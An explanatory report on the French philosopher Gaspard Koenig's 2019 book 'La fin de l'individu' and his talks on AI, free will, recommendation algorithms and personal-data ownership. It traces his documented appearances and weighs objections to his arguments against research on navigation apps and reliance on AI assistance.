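# Gaspard Koenig's broadcasts and lectures on "La fin de l'individu", 2019–2020

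## Koenig, his book and the appearances that can be traced

Gaspard Koenig is a French philosopher, essayist and novelist who writes mainly about individual liberty. In September 2019 he published *La fin de l'individu* ("The End of the Individual"), an account of his journey round the world to question people who build, fund, regulate and study artificial intelligence (AI). He returned more worried about people losing the habit of deciding for themselves than about machines destroying humanity. He was still presenting that case to live audiences in 2025.

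Koenig studied philosophy at an École normale supérieure, one of a few highly selective French colleges with that name. According to the interview *Gaspard Koenig* (2016), he then wrote speeches for Christine Lagarde, who was finance minister at the time, and advised the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development in London on strategy. In 2013 he founded the think tank GenerationLibre. By 2016 he was also writing columns for *Les Echos* and the *Financial Times* and teaching at Sciences Po, the Paris university for politics and public affairs. Worldcrunch's introduction to a more recent podcast mentions that he ran for the French presidency and has a small farm in Normandy.

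Koenig is usually called a "classical liberal", someone in the political tradition that puts individual liberty, property and limited power first. Ungern Sternberg (2021), in *Gaspard Kœnig, La fin de l'individu*, a review from the University of Trier, uses the label to explain Koenig's criticism of AI, arguing that a liberal of this kind will object to anything that endangers free will.

Koenig's liberalism is less friendly to business than the label might suggest. Clément (2020), in *[Interview] Gaspard Koenig*, questioned him about it for the weekly *Valeurs Actuelles*. Koenig answered that liberalism defends the individual against economic rents, political oppression and religious fanaticism, and that the state has a leading part in that defence. He complained that some liberals since the 1980s have confused free markets with the worship of conglomerates. He also gave up an assumption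 that many economists had relied on, saying that after the findings of psychology and neuroscience, liberals can no longer repeat that people are by nature rational and responsible for their choices. That concession matters for his view of AI because, if people's choices were always rational and fully their own, software that suggests what to watch or buy would be little more than a convenience.

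Koenig uses two more terms throughout his discussion of the subject. Autonomy means living by one's own choices and rules. Free will (*libre arbitre*), as Koenig uses it, is the capacity to deliberate and reach one's own decision. He connects the two in the introduction to *Das Ende des Individuums*, the German edition of the book. As a liberal, he writes, he defends an individual who is free in his decisions and responsible for his actions, and who therefore exercises "a kind of" free will. Individual rights, markets, the vote and criminal justice all presuppose such a person.

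The hedge in "a kind of" matters because Koenig does not claim that human decisions are uncaused. Enjalbert (2019), reviewing the book for *Philosophie magazine*, links his position to the American philosopher Daniel Dennett and calls it compatibilist, meaning that determinism and freedom can coexist. On this view, people can learn what influences them, think it over, and still make the resulting choice their own. Koenig reverses the French term for free will, *libre arbitre*, to *arbitre libre* to mark this more modest claim. Another review, Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Vive l'arbitre libre*, explains the reversed phrase as our own deliberation. A brain scan showing the causes of a decision would therefore not refute him. He fears a society in which people have stopped deliberating.

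### The book and the journey behind it

Éditions de l'Observatoire and the weekly *Le Point* co-published Koenig's 400-page *La fin de l'individu* on 11 September 2019, according to a distributor's listing. Koenig argues that AI, by predicting, optimising and manipulating behaviour on a large scale, threatens the autonomous and responsible individual on whom the Enlightenment built its institutions. He does not see it as a threat to the survival of the species or to people's jobs.

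Koenig took the question from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In *Homo Deus*, Harari had predicted that practical uses of AI would end free will, and that democracy, the free market and human rights would not survive without it. Koenig calls this conclusion the starting point of his journey, and he eventually discussed it with Harari in Tel Aviv. He later told the sociologist Ivan Napreenko that he had taken Harari's ideas because they were strong and open to dispute, rethought them, and looked at what followed for public policy and technology. ForkLog, a site that covers the bitcoin industry, published that interview, *ChatGPT — the Antonym of Wikipedia* (Napreenko, 2023), in October 2023, soon after the Russian edition of the book came out.

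Koenig already had a habit of travelling to test ideas. He told Clément that he had gone to Colorado to look at drug liberalisation, to Brazil for universal income, to Finland for open prisons and to Switzerland for direct democracy. For AI he travelled west around the world, through Cambridge, Oxford, Boston, New York, Washington, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Shanghai, Beijing, Tel Aviv and Copenhagen, and ended in Paris. He counts 125 interviews over several months, with researchers, entrepreneurs, investors, professors, legislators and artists. Among them, Enjalbert picks out the mathematician Cédric Villani, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb. Koenig also spoke to John Gaughan, a stage illusionist in Los Angeles who had spent decades rebuilding the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess "automaton" with a human player hidden inside. Gaughan told him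 that AI was also an illusion and belonged to the illusionist's trade.

Koenig probably made the journey in the summer of 2018, not in 2019 as Napreenko states. He describes four weeks on the American west coast and a Californian summer, and Enjalbert had already reviewed the finished book by 20 August 2019.

The 125 interviews are reportage, as Koenig acknowledges. He often arrived in a city with half his diary empty and filled it as he met people. In Silicon Valley, he found, cold emails went unanswered and nearly every meeting depended on an introduction, so his sample leans towards people his contacts already knew. Five of the twelve cities are American and two are Chinese, although China became central to his argument. When Napreenko asked whether he regretted not interviewing more Chinese people, he talked about their optimism without saying whether he did. He also admits that he never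 got past the introduction of the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, and he claims only a *teinture* of the subject, Montaigne's word for a light colouring of knowledge.

Koenig opens the book with Eliezer Yudkowsky's refusal to meet him. Yudkowsky, the American researcher best known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity, answered his request with a single line, "Sorry, I can't help you." Koenig went on to dismiss superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, as a myth. He had not talked to Yudkowsky, but he did travel to Berkeley to see Russell, who also takes the danger seriously.

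### What can be confirmed for 2019 and 2020

Only one appearance from these two years has a page confirming it. Koenig was due to speak about artificial intelligence and free will at the Paris campus of SKEMA, a French business school, on Wednesday 29 January 2020. Professor François Régis Chaumartin organised the event for students of the new Master of Science in Artificial Intelligence for Business Transformation. The announcement, SKEMA Business School's *Conference of Gaspard Koenig* (2020), lists no other speaker and includes no invitation to the general public.

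The only surviving record is SKEMA Business School's summary of Koenig's book, written before the event. It says that society should be cautious about AI because it will erode people's capacity for critical judgement, as it already does when they blindly follow an algorithm's advice on a film or a route. The summary is weak evidence of what Koenig told the students and no evidence of how they replied. The students were training to bring AI into companies, so they would have been an interesting group to warn about recommendation algorithms, which use data about people to suggest what they should watch, buy, read or do next.

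Searches by broadcaster name found no programme page for Koenig on this subject from 2019 or 2020 at the public radio stations France Culture and France Inter, the Franco-German television channel Arte or the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Searches also found no recordings or transcripts of filmed talks. Public Sénat, the French Senate's television channel, and the Belgian public broadcasters have not been checked.

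The gap in the record does not show that Koenig stayed off the air. He was a newspaper columnist with a think tank behind him, a national weekly had co-published his book, and a leading philosophy magazine had reviewed it three weeks before it went on sale. It would be surprising if no radio producer had contacted him that autumn. Old programme pages disappear, which probably explains the gap. Because of it, however, nobody can responsibly quote him from a broadcast of those years. The wording of his case has to come from the book and from press interviews, each with its own date.

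Koenig may in fact have made few appearances in the later part of 2020. When Clément's interview appeared on 13 May, France had just been through its first Covid lockdown, and Koenig was planning to cross Europe on horseback, following Montaigne's route. The ride took five months and he published a book about it in 2021, so he may well have spent much of the second half of 2020 riding.

That interview is the only press conversation from the period with a firm date and a full text. It is mostly about the future of liberalism after the epidemic, and AI is a side topic. On digital technology, Koenig argues for private ownership of personal data and defends StopCovid, the French government's voluntary contact-tracing app. His defence of the app is evidence that he is not an enemy of technology.

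### The subject in 2025 and after

Koenig's later books turned to soil, farming and gardens, and national radio invited him to discuss these subjects. Centre Chastel (2025), an art history research centre, lists a 49-minute edition of France Inter's *L'Heure philo* from 31 January 2025, in which he and the garden historian Monique Mosser discussed his essay *Agrophilosophie*.

Radio Orient's *Et si on en parlait ?* (2025), broadcast on 15 February, brought Koenig together with Clément Perrin, director of studies at the think tank Millénaire, for a 33-minute programme on how AI is changing society. The station still lists the audio. Perrin argued that Europe had fallen behind China and the United States and needed an "Airbus" of AI, a joint industrial champion like the aircraft maker. In the only line the station quotes from him, Koenig said the AI revolution was more than technological and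 was changing our relation to the world, to nature and to our own humanity. The line mentions nature but not free will, which fits the direction of his books since 2021. However, one quoted sentence is too little to show that his argument had changed.

In May he took part in a free two-day public debate at the Centre Pompidou in Paris, with around thirty experts and artists. The programme from IRCAM (2025), the music research institute that co-produced the event, lists him in a session on Sunday 25 May entitled "Can AI help us govern?". This appearance is better supported than the SKEMA lecture because another speaker wrote about it afterwards. In Cybernetic Forests' *Democracy & the AI Question*, the American artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio recalls sitting on the "against" side with Koenig, Charleyne Biondi and Olivier Alexandre, a line-up slightly different from the printed one. Salvaggio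 published the remarks he had prepared, which were cut short at the event because translation took up time, but he did not report what Koenig said.

Supermiro's *Gaspard Koenig Conference* (2025), an entry in a Luxembourg events guide, announced a lecture for 6 October called "The End of the Individual, an Investigation into AI". The lecture reused the title of Koenig's 2019 book, six years after its publication and almost three years after ChatGPT's release. The host was Vauban, the French school in Luxembourg. Koenig was to speak to its older pupils in the afternoon and to the general public in the evening, in the school's Jeanne Moreau amphitheatre, with a bookseller present.

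A single news search found no confirmed appearance by Koenig on AI in 2026, but that isn't enough to rule one out. In February 2026, the Institut Diderot, a French think tank, published a talk he had given in November 2024 on how the collapse of living nature affects liberal thought, in *Nature et liberté en 2050* (Koenig, 2026).

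## The argument he put to general audiences, step by step

Koenig sets aside the fear of extinction and argues that people follow software's advice on films and routes until they stop deliberating. In his account, the software comes to know them better than they know themselves, and its advice favours the group over the person who asked. He says China is comfortable with this but the West should not be. Most of the argument dates from the 2019 book, and SKEMA told its students to expect the warning about films and routes in January 2020. His neatest illustration, a ladder with ten rungs, comes from Napreenko's October 2023 interview, so audiences in 2019 and 2020 may not have heard it.

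### From extinction to convenience

Koenig dismisses the fear that AI will destroy humanity because, in his view, AI reproduces the results of thinking without the process. A child who has seen one cat will recognise cats for life, he told Napreenko, while a machine needs millions of pictures that people have already sorted. In the book, he also rewrites a 2018 headline about an AI that beat fifteen Chinese doctors at diagnosing brain tumours. In his version, thousands of doctors, by labelling tens of thousands of scans, together did better than fifteen colleagues. This argument was about the systems of 2018 and is a poor guide to later ones. Someone who does fear extinction could still accept the rest of his case.

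He warns instead of the loss of judgement. In March 2020 the French weekly *La Vie*, which had about 450,000 readers, presented this idea to a general audience. Tournier (2020), in *Intelligence artificielle Sommes-nous encore libres ?*, summarised Koenig's fear as machines replacing people in making decisions. Her own example was satellite navigation, which keeps drivers on a preset route and discourages them from wandering.

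This step of the argument depends on recommendation algorithms and nudges. Fourneret and Yvert, two researchers in Grenoble, explain in *Digital Normativity* (2019) why recommendations might matter for free will. A shop's software bases its suggestions on what a customer and other customers have bought, without access to their reasons. The suggestions then affect what people buy next, and those purchases become new data.

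A nudge presents options in a way that steers people's choice without forbidding any option. Tournier's example is a hotel website warning that only one room is left. Koenig uses the word much more widely, for advertisements, notifications, recommendations and spam. He thinks people put up with these because none of them takes away a freedom. He compares the process to passing through turnstiles. In Enjalbert's account, people go through one after another in work, justice and love, and hand over a choice each time because it is comfortable and efficient.

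Koenig illustrates the point with his own habits in *Digital Feudalism*, an excerpt from the book's 2023 Russian edition. He says he switches off his location in Google Maps so that he has to find his own way instead of following the blue dot. On the music service Deezer, he picks from a list he has defined, such as sonatas. He leaves YouTube when the video he chose ends, and admits that this is hard.

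But people can follow advice and still be able to do without it. A driver who lets a phone choose the route may be thinking about something more important. One of Koenig's interviews also suggests that people conformed before the software existed. Alex Elias, founder of the recommendation company Qloo, told him that most Americans on the service named the Bible as their favourite book and the latest blockbuster as their favourite film. Elias feared that an optimising algorithm would keep steering them towards the most conventional choices, so he added some randomness and let users set criteria. But Qloo had not created those tastes, and Elias conceded that most people want to disappear into the crowd.

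### Evidence on reliance and judgement

To show erosion, Koenig would need evidence that people do worse once the help has gone. In 2019 he had examples and interviews, but better evidence has appeared since. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports a series of randomised controlled trials with 1,222 participants, on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI assistance improved performance in the short term, but people then performed significantly worse without it and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that AI leads people to expect immediate answers and denies them the experience of working through a difficulty.

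This result is close to what Koenig feared, and the random assignment makes it much stronger evidence than his anecdotes. The trials used maths problems, though, which have right answers, while Koenig is mainly worried about people deciding what they want. An assistant that solves a problem also takes over more of the work than a list of suggested films does. AI help does seem able to weaken unaided effort, but these trials don't settle the much larger claim that years of film recommendations weaken a person's judgement about a career or a vote.

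There is evidence of conformity in route choice. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024), using real recommendations from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. They raised the share of drivers following a service from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points and ran each setting ten times. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with small random errors to imitate human choice.

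In the simulation, the number of road segments in use rose very slightly when few drivers followed a navigation app. When all drivers followed one, it fell by 12–14% in Florence, 10–14% in Rome and 4–7% in Milan. This supports Koenig's worry about standardised behaviour, but the simulation cannot show whether those drivers have become worse at finding their own way.

### Harari's claim and Koenig's answer

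Koenig next turns to Harari, whose bestseller many of his readers probably knew. In the introduction, he asks why people would still need a vote, or should answer for a crime, if an algorithm knows them better than they know themselves and offers more rational choices than any they could make.

Harari gave a personal example at Stanford in April 2019, which Lev-Ram (2019) reported in *When Artificial Intelligence Knows Too Much (or Too Little) About You*. He told the audience that he had not realised he was gay until he was 21, although he was with himself 24 hours a day, and that an AI could have worked it out sooner. He then asked what would happen if the algorithm gave that information to advertisers or an authoritarian regime instead of the person concerned. He advised people to get to know themselves better because they now have competition.

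The reviewer for Le Quotidien du Médecin responded to a gentler version of the remark, in which AI would have spared Harari much torment. "Perhaps", the reviewer wrote, but algorithms remove the element of chance that people need to avoid repeating themselves, and comfortable recommendations eliminate deliberation. This follows Koenig's argument in the reviewer's own words.

This is not a very convincing reply to the example. Learning a fact about yourself is different from having someone else make your decision. A boy who learned at fifteen that he was gay would have had more to deliberate about, and six more years to do it. Harari's own worry about who else receives the information is harder to dismiss.

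Koenig agrees with much of Harari's diagnosis. He accepts that an act may be voluntary, in that nobody forced it, and still not be free. He also accepts that liberals can't keep saying the customer is always right if an algorithm has produced the customer's motives. But he resists the conclusion that liberal institutions are therefore finished.

Koenig bases his resistance on a modest kind of freedom he calls *arbitre libre*. Enjalbert quotes him describing it as a kind of reflection on one's own intentions, through which people master the process that comes before a choice. For example, a driver might knowingly take a side road instead of the optimised route, or a reader might decide which books a shop's software may base its suggestions on. Enjalbert adds Leibniz's idea that the connection between causes and effects gives people a means of escaping fate. On this account, a correct prediction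 of what someone will do does not make them less free, provided that they did the thinking themselves.

That seems to me a description of freedom that survives prediction but not necessarily manipulation.

Software can also affect the reflection itself, for instance by determining which side roads a driver hears about. Koenig sees this problem, so he asks for legal remedies as well as personal discipline.

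### The ladder and the navigation app

Koenig's next claim, which he made to Napreenko, is that the choice AI offers him is best for him and the rest of society together, but may not be best for him alone. He calls this utilitarian. Utilitarianism is the view that the right choice is the one with the best total result for everyone affected.

He explained it with a ladder of ten rungs. Five people stand on rung five, then four of them move up to rung seven and one drops to rung three. The four gain eight rungs between them and the other loses two, so the average rises from 5 to 6.2 and a utilitarian approves. A liberal of Koenig's kind asks whether the person who dropped to rung three consented.

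The example is less troubling if the five people take turns in the lowest place. If each is there one time in five, everyone also averages 6.2, and all of them might agree to the arrangement in advance. Koenig's objection is strongest when the same person keeps losing, or when nobody has told the five what the rule is.

His real-world example is satellite navigation, which he said does not necessarily give each driver the best route but improves traffic overall. The publisher made the same claim about Google Maps in its description of the 2021 German edition, so the idea was associated with the book well before the interview.

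Traffic researchers have standard terms for this distinction, which *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (2026) defines. In a Wardrop equilibrium, each driver takes the route with the lowest travel cost for that driver. At the social optimum, the total travel cost of all drivers is as low as possible. The two can differ, and the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) concludes that drivers who each minimise their own travel time can't be relied on to minimise congestion.

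A columnist in L'Humanité (2023) described a case where the gap is large. The figures work if 1,000 cars an hour travel from A to B, through either C or D. Roads AC and DB each take an hour when all 1,000 cars use them and half an hour when 500 do. Roads AD and CB always take an hour. The cars split evenly, and everyone arrives in an hour and a half. If the authorities add a very fast link from C to D, each driver does best by taking AC, the link and then DB. All 1,000 cars then use the same two roads, and the trip takes two hours. Software that ignored the link would save every driver half an hour. Putting the group first leaves nobody worse off in this case, unlike on Koenig's ladder.

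The columnist distinguished a "selfish" GPS, which works only for its user, from a "social" one that would improve travel for everybody. Koenig's claim amounts to saying that ordinary apps are already social. Most of the evidence points the other way:

- Cabannes, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and found that users saved 6.5% of their travel time on average. An average gain alone would not refute Koenig, because the average also rises on his ladder. But users whom the app moved off their original route saved 12.5%, and they are the people who ought to lose if the app were sacrificing some drivers for the rest.
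- The Register (2016) reported research on several cities in which a small number of drivers accepted slightly less convenient routes and congestion fell by as much as 30%. Apps that already put the group first would not have left so large a gain unclaimed.
- Cornacchia and colleagues assume that the services optimise each request separately, since a service can't make drivers comply with a plan for the whole city. In heavy traffic in Rome, widespread use of Google Maps raised emissions 2.2% above the level with no app at all, and Bing Maps raised them 9.1%. In Milan, Google Maps cut them by about a fifth.

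These results leave some room for doubt because the companies keep their algorithms private, and Cornacchia and colleagues used typical traffic conditions instead of live ones. Google Research has also described coordinating a small fraction of trips to relieve crowded roads, with benefits for people who don't use the app. This comes closest to Koenig's description, but Google's researchers present it as a blueprint for managing traffic, which suggests that navigation didn't normally work this way. His claim was probably wrong about the apps his listeners had on their phones in 2019 or 2020.

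A weaker version of the argument is easier to defend. CNRS Le Journal's *L'optimisation face aux considérations éthiques* points out that the "best" route may be the fastest, the shortest or the cheapest, and that somebody has to choose between them. A driver who accepts the default route lets the company make that choice.

Koenig's other examples also involve the company's interests. He complained to Napreenko about a film projector that worked only with Netflix, Google Play and YouTube, and that made him sign in to a Google account before it pushed content at him. He blamed commercial motives. The complaint is a good one, but it doesn't fit the ladder, because the business gains and the average viewer may be no better off. Koenig moves between software that serves the user too well, software that serves society and software that serves its owner, each of which could threaten autonomy for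 a different reason.

### China and the individual

Koenig told Napreenko that in a Confucian society such as China, virtue means fitting in, so a system that raises the average at one person's expense looks natural and even moral. He contrasted this with Western thought, which he traced to Socrates, who taught people to think for themselves and opposed authority. He said that when engineers at Alibaba share data with the police, people in China see nothing wrong in helping to catch criminals, whereas Westerners value privacy and distrust the police.

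This is vivid but very broad. Koenig described Confucius as a contemporary of Socrates who never opposed authority, but by the usual dates Confucius died about a decade before Socrates was born, and the tradition he founded expects a good official to object when a ruler does wrong. Koenig also offered no survey of Chinese attitudes to privacy, and his own impressions came from visits to two cities.

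The book makes a more complicated comparison. Ungern Sternberg describes it as three-way, in which China embraces technology even if it destroys freedom, Europe loves freedom but is suicidally hostile to technology, and the United States takes a middle path shaped by Protestantism. In the introduction, Koenig asks what difference remains between Google and the Chinese Communist Party if both use the same nudges for the same utilitarian ends. If they do, the United States and China differ less in what their software does than in whether their philosophies can justify it. Koenig gave Napreenko a French example of the drift he fears, the approval of "smart" surveillance cameras for the Olympic Games.

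### Why the case was easy to follow, and what it left out

Koenig tells the story as an outsider who struggles with PowerPoint. He arrives in New York with an ear infection, realises just before a meeting at IBM that he has forgotten his cufflinks, and rushes into a laundry, where the owner thinks of sewing his cuffs closed. He started out knowing little about machine learning, so readers new to the subject can learn along with him. He then takes his examples from everyday life, such as the blue dot on a map, which people can recognise without a theory of free will.

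Koenig modelled his journey on that of Tocqueville, who went to America in the nineteenth century to see how democracy would work in the future. Koenig told Napreenko that people must now go to China to see a society governed by AI. He also borrowed Tocqueville's idea of a healthy fear that keeps people alert. Ungern Sternberg sees the same model in the chapter on AI's effects, where Koenig predicts art without artists, science without causes and law without anyone responsible. The reviewer for *Le Quotidien du Médecin* was less impressed by the comparison and thought Koenig closer to Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber, the journalist who wrote *Le Défi américain*.

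Koenig drew on Montaigne to show that unwanted messages are an old problem that discipline can manage. Montaigne had written about the greed for news that makes people break off a conversation to open a letter.

The pitch lacked a comparison with how people made decisions before these tools. Drivers asked passers-by, filmgoers followed critics and friends, and many people chose a career because a parent had. The tools also make some users more independent, such as a stranger who can cross a city without asking for help. Koenig makes fun of the poet Paul Valéry, who complained in the 1930s that people leafed through books instead of reading them and that neither post nor telephone had bothered Plato. A sceptical listener could see Koenig's own complaint in the same way. His best defence is that letters and telephones did not collect data on people to work out what would hold their attention.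 But he gave no estimate of how much less people deliberate as a result.

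## His remedies and the objections put to him

Koenig's main remedy is to give people legal ownership of the data they generate, so that a company has to accept their terms before it can use that data to steer them. He also proposed a right to wander and dissent, a European manifesto, more competition between platforms and a set of personal habits. By 2023 he had added a proposal to ban social networks for under-16s.

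No broadcast from 2019 or 2020 was available for this report, so the objections come from a public debate in 2018, reviews of the book and Napreenko's interview for ForkLog, whose questions date from October 2023.

### Ownership of personal data

Data ownership means that individuals have a legal property right over the data they generate. Koenig's think tank, GenerationLibre, argued for it in January 2018, and later that year he defended it against Pierre Bellanger, the founder of the radio station Skyrock. The Institut Diderot published the exchange, including questions from the audience, as *Données personnelles* (Bellanger and Koenig, 2018). Koenig told the audience that he had already presented the idea on *Quotidien*, a popular television show, and that a great many viewers had sent him messages asking where to get the money. The broadcast predates the book, but it gives some idea of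 how people outside think tanks reacted to the proposal.

Koenig considers the money secondary. In the chapter excerpted in *Digital Feudalism*, he compares internet users to medieval serfs, who gave their lord much of their harvest in return for "free" use of his mill and bakehouse. An owner of data could refuse to let any AI process it, just as a peasant who owns a field may grow nothing but thistles and brambles on it.

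He imagines each person keeping their data in a digital wallet. The owner would decide in advance who may use which data and in exchange for what. These terms would be written into a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, and any site that connects to the wallet would have to accept them. Koenig would give his health data to researchers for free, sell his shopping data and withhold his location, even if he then had to pay for a navigation app such as Waze. Intermediaries modelled on copyright societies would negotiate the prices.

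The wallet would restore choice by letting people deliberate in advance about what data to give recommendation algorithms, which would receive nothing more. At present people click "I agree" on terms they cannot negotiate, usually while trying to do something else. Koenig complains that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, only made them click more often.

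GenerationLibre covered the economics in a second report, *Aux data, citoyens !*, published within days of the book. In it, Leger and Bentata (2019) start from a "privacy paradox", in which people tell pollsters that they care about their data and then give it away. They blame the lack of a price, since users cannot weigh a cost they never see. GenerationLibre's press release, *« Aux data, citoyens ! »* (2019), sets out two models. In the contractual model, users pay for a service with either data or money. In the proprietary model, they keep their data in a wallet and authorise each use separately.

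Putting a price on personal data might not have the effect Leger and Bentata hope for. They put Facebook's advertising revenue at €32 a year for each European user, or about nine cents a day. Users could afford to refuse to share their data at that price, which suits Koenig. But Leger and Bentata also cite experiments in which people handed over data because they thought it worthless, and a price of nine cents a day could confirm that belief.

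### Wandering, competition and personal habits

The reviewer for Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that the book calls for a European manifesto to defend the rights to wander, to live on the margins and to dissent. These are more like principles than laws. The data wallet comes closest to putting them into practice, because software that doesn't know where people are or what they usually do is less able to redirect them. Koenig was preparing to go wandering himself when Clément interviewed him in May 2020, and he admired Montaigne for never keeping to his itinerary.

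To promote competition, Koenig preferred property rights over data to antitrust law. He told the 2018 audience that antitrust law intervenes from above, while property rights would let users withdraw their data themselves. He welcomed portability, the GDPR right to move one's data to another service, as a step in that direction. He also suggested that governments charge VAT on data sales instead of trying to tax the American giants directly. By May 2020 he was calling the concentration of companies, especially digital ones, one of the greatest problems of the age.

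He calls his personal habits, which each take a small decision back from software, a Stoicism 2.0. In the book he notes friends' birthdays in a diary instead of waiting for LinkedIn to remind him. In 2023 he told Napreenko that he had disabled all notifications, switched his phone off while writing in the morning, and studied the route to an unfamiliar place beforehand to memorise it. He also recommended anonymous searches, which keep a person's earlier queries from affecting the results. He doesn't think these habits are enough, and in the book he calls such tricks laughable as long as platforms have almost unlimited access to everyone's data.

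### What came later

In the 2023 interview, Koenig says he had proposed a bill for the under-16s ban. He defends the ban partly on grounds of class. He argues that Silicon Valley parents keep their own children away from screens while working-class children have smartphones from the age of two, so technology widens a gap that education had already opened. In the same interview, he backs an Austrian proposal to protect the use of cash in the constitution.

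The ban is hard to reconcile with his earlier dislike of paternalism. In 2018 he flatly rejected an argument he attributed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, that the law should protect people from misusing their own data. One could reply that children are different, as John Stuart Mill, whom Koenig cites on consent, thought. But if algorithms manipulate people from childhood, as Koenig says, it is hard to fully trust the choices they make at 18.

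His central proposal has still not become law. Génération Libre's *Fuites de données en France* (20 May 2026) again asks for a property right in the Civil Code, now mainly to compensate victims of data leaks and give companies a reason to invest in security. By then the French data protection authority was receiving 24 leak notifications a day. Grégory Lenne, who wrote the underlying study, argues more from security than from free will.

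### Can anyone own data that involves other people?

Bellanger had argued for something close to data ownership in a 2014 book and then changed his mind. He said people imagine data as a bag of marbles, when it is more like a ball of wool that unwinds when you pull one end. A diary, for example, contains other people's contact details and appointments. In his medical example, volunteers let researchers compare their supermarket receipts with cases of colon cancer, and the researchers find that a certain pattern of shopping goes with a higher risk. An insurer can then charge more to a shopper with that pattern who never took part.

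Koenig answered the objection about the diary by predicting that technology would divide shared data finely enough for each person in a group photograph to decide whether software may recognise them. Such control doesn't help the shopper, because the volunteers sold only their own data. She could withhold her receipts, but the insurer might treat her refusal as a bad sign. Recommendations raise the same difficulty, because software trained on data from millions of willing users may need very little information about an unwilling one to determine how to steer him. This seems the most serious weakness in the proposal, since Koenig designed it to protect people who refuse.

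Bellanger also predicted that a market in data would end in monopoly. He relied on Metcalfe's law, which makes a network's value proportional to the square of its number of users. One more user therefore adds (n + 1)² − n², or 2n + 1, to the value of a network with n users. A platform with a million users gains about a thousand times as much from a newcomer as one with a thousand users, so it can always outbid the smaller platform. Koenig replied that the right not to sell would encourage competition, but this does not answer the argument from Metcalfe's law. He could have questioned whether the law applies to data, since it concerns people who can contact one another, whereas the millionth shopping record usually improves a program less than the thousandth did.

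Julien Aubert, a member of parliament in the audience, objected that a lorry driver has little bargaining power against Google and might learn years later that his data had helped to build the AI that replaced him. Koenig wanted the state to make sure that contracts were fair and sellers informed. For people too poor to refuse a sale, he pointed to another of his proposals, a universal income. Data ownership would then need this much larger reform to protect rich and poor alike.

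Alain Grangé-Cabane, of the Conseil d'État, asked whether someone who sold data would also give up the right to have it corrected or erased. Koenig first took this for more paternalism. He then allowed that a layer of fundamental rights could stay outside the market, citing Mill's view that people cannot sell themselves into slavery. This concession is sensible, but it makes the sale more like a licence, as Bellanger had said it would have to be.

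### Would Europe lose competitiveness?

Napreenko suggested in 2023 that legal limits on technology would make Europe less competitive. Koenig answered that his proposals would reduce efficiency, not competition. He said that competition made firms more efficient in an industrial economy, but that it makes them less efficient with AI, which works best on pooled data. This, he said, is why China builds huge monopolies that draw on information about the whole population. He said people would have to decide whether they valued efficiency or freedom more.

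This answers a slightly different question, since competitiveness is about how Europe does against other economies, while competition is about firms within a market. The published interview is a translation, so the slip may not be Koenig's. But his reasoning strengthens Napreenko's point, because it implies that the Chinese model will produce more efficient AI.

Koenig would let the state expropriate especially important data, as it takes land for infrastructure, but only in exceptional cases and under a court's control. In the book, he concedes that his remedies would make smart cities less smart, and that room for individual deviation would cause accidents and carbon emissions. He does not estimate the total loss. Enjalbert describes him as looking for a third way between technological "suicide" and leaving the field to autocrats. Whether such a way exists depends on how large that loss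 is. Some of the accidents would also harm people who never chose to deviate. Koenig asks whether the person who drops down his ladder consented, and he should ask the same about these people.

### Is technology neutral?

Koenig accepts technological neutrality, the claim that a technology carries no political values of its own and that its users decide its effects. He told Napreenko that Elon Musk and Jacques Ellul, the French critic of technological society, both reject it, from opposite sides. When Koenig uses AI to identify a plant from its leaf, he doesn't feel his phone pushing him towards any public preference.

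His evidence came from *The Dawn of Everything*, by the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, from which he concludes that some communities settled down after the first farming tools appeared while others stayed nomadic. He had made a similar point to Clément in 2020, when he drew on the historian Christophe Studeny to say that stagecoaches were already competing for speed records in the late seventeenth century, so the desire for speed came before the machines.

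Napreenko, citing Matteo Pasquinelli's research, objected that the history of AI is full of ideological choices that at least predispose the technology to certain uses. Koenig replied that commercial uses may carry an ideology but the technology does not. He gave the example of the 1990s internet, which was open until advertising and targeting took over.

His examples show that a tool does not dictate a single outcome, but not that it leaves every outcome equally easy. In La Grande Conversation's *Aux miroirs de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), the philosopher Anne Alombert recalls Plato's question in the *Phaedrus* about what writing does to memory. Writing changed how people remembered and passed on knowledge, whatever any one writer used it for. Koenig also undercuts himself by implying that AI suits some kinds of society better than others, and so is not neutral between them. In the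 same interview, he agrees with the investor Peter Thiel that AI is "a communist thing" and says that it fits China perfectly.

Ungern Sternberg reaches the same difficulty by a different argument. In a warm review, Ungern Sternberg calls the book the most stimulating they have read on the subject, but insists that some of Koenig's claims need contradicting. In particular, the reviewer asks whether his quarrel is really with utilitarianism. Utilitarianism does underlie many uses of AI, but AI can also serve a dictator or, the reviewer hopes, a free person. Koenig can hardly disagree if he thinks technology is neutral. But then his real targets are the goals and business models behind the software, and he needs a separate argument to blame AI itself.

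### Why legal limits but no moratorium?

In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Koenig told Napreenko that relatively few of the signatories were AI experts and that most were astrophysicists, philosophers and sociologists. This is a poor argument, because the signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern machine learning, and Stuart Russell, whom Koenig had travelled to Berkeley to meet.

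His position is still consistent, because he objects to moratoria "for invented reasons" and thinks the harm to children and to free choice is real. He also does not oppose every ban on a technology, since he cites the broad rejection of human cloning as proof that societies can decide such things. His disagreement with the letter is therefore about the danger, and it depends on what he believes machines can do.

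### Does he need a free will that determinism denies?

One objection is that if every decision has causes, an algorithm is just one more, and it may be unclear what Koenig wants to protect. His compatibilist answer is that people are free when they reflect on what moves them and act on that knowledge. This meets the objection because people can reflect even if everything has a cause.

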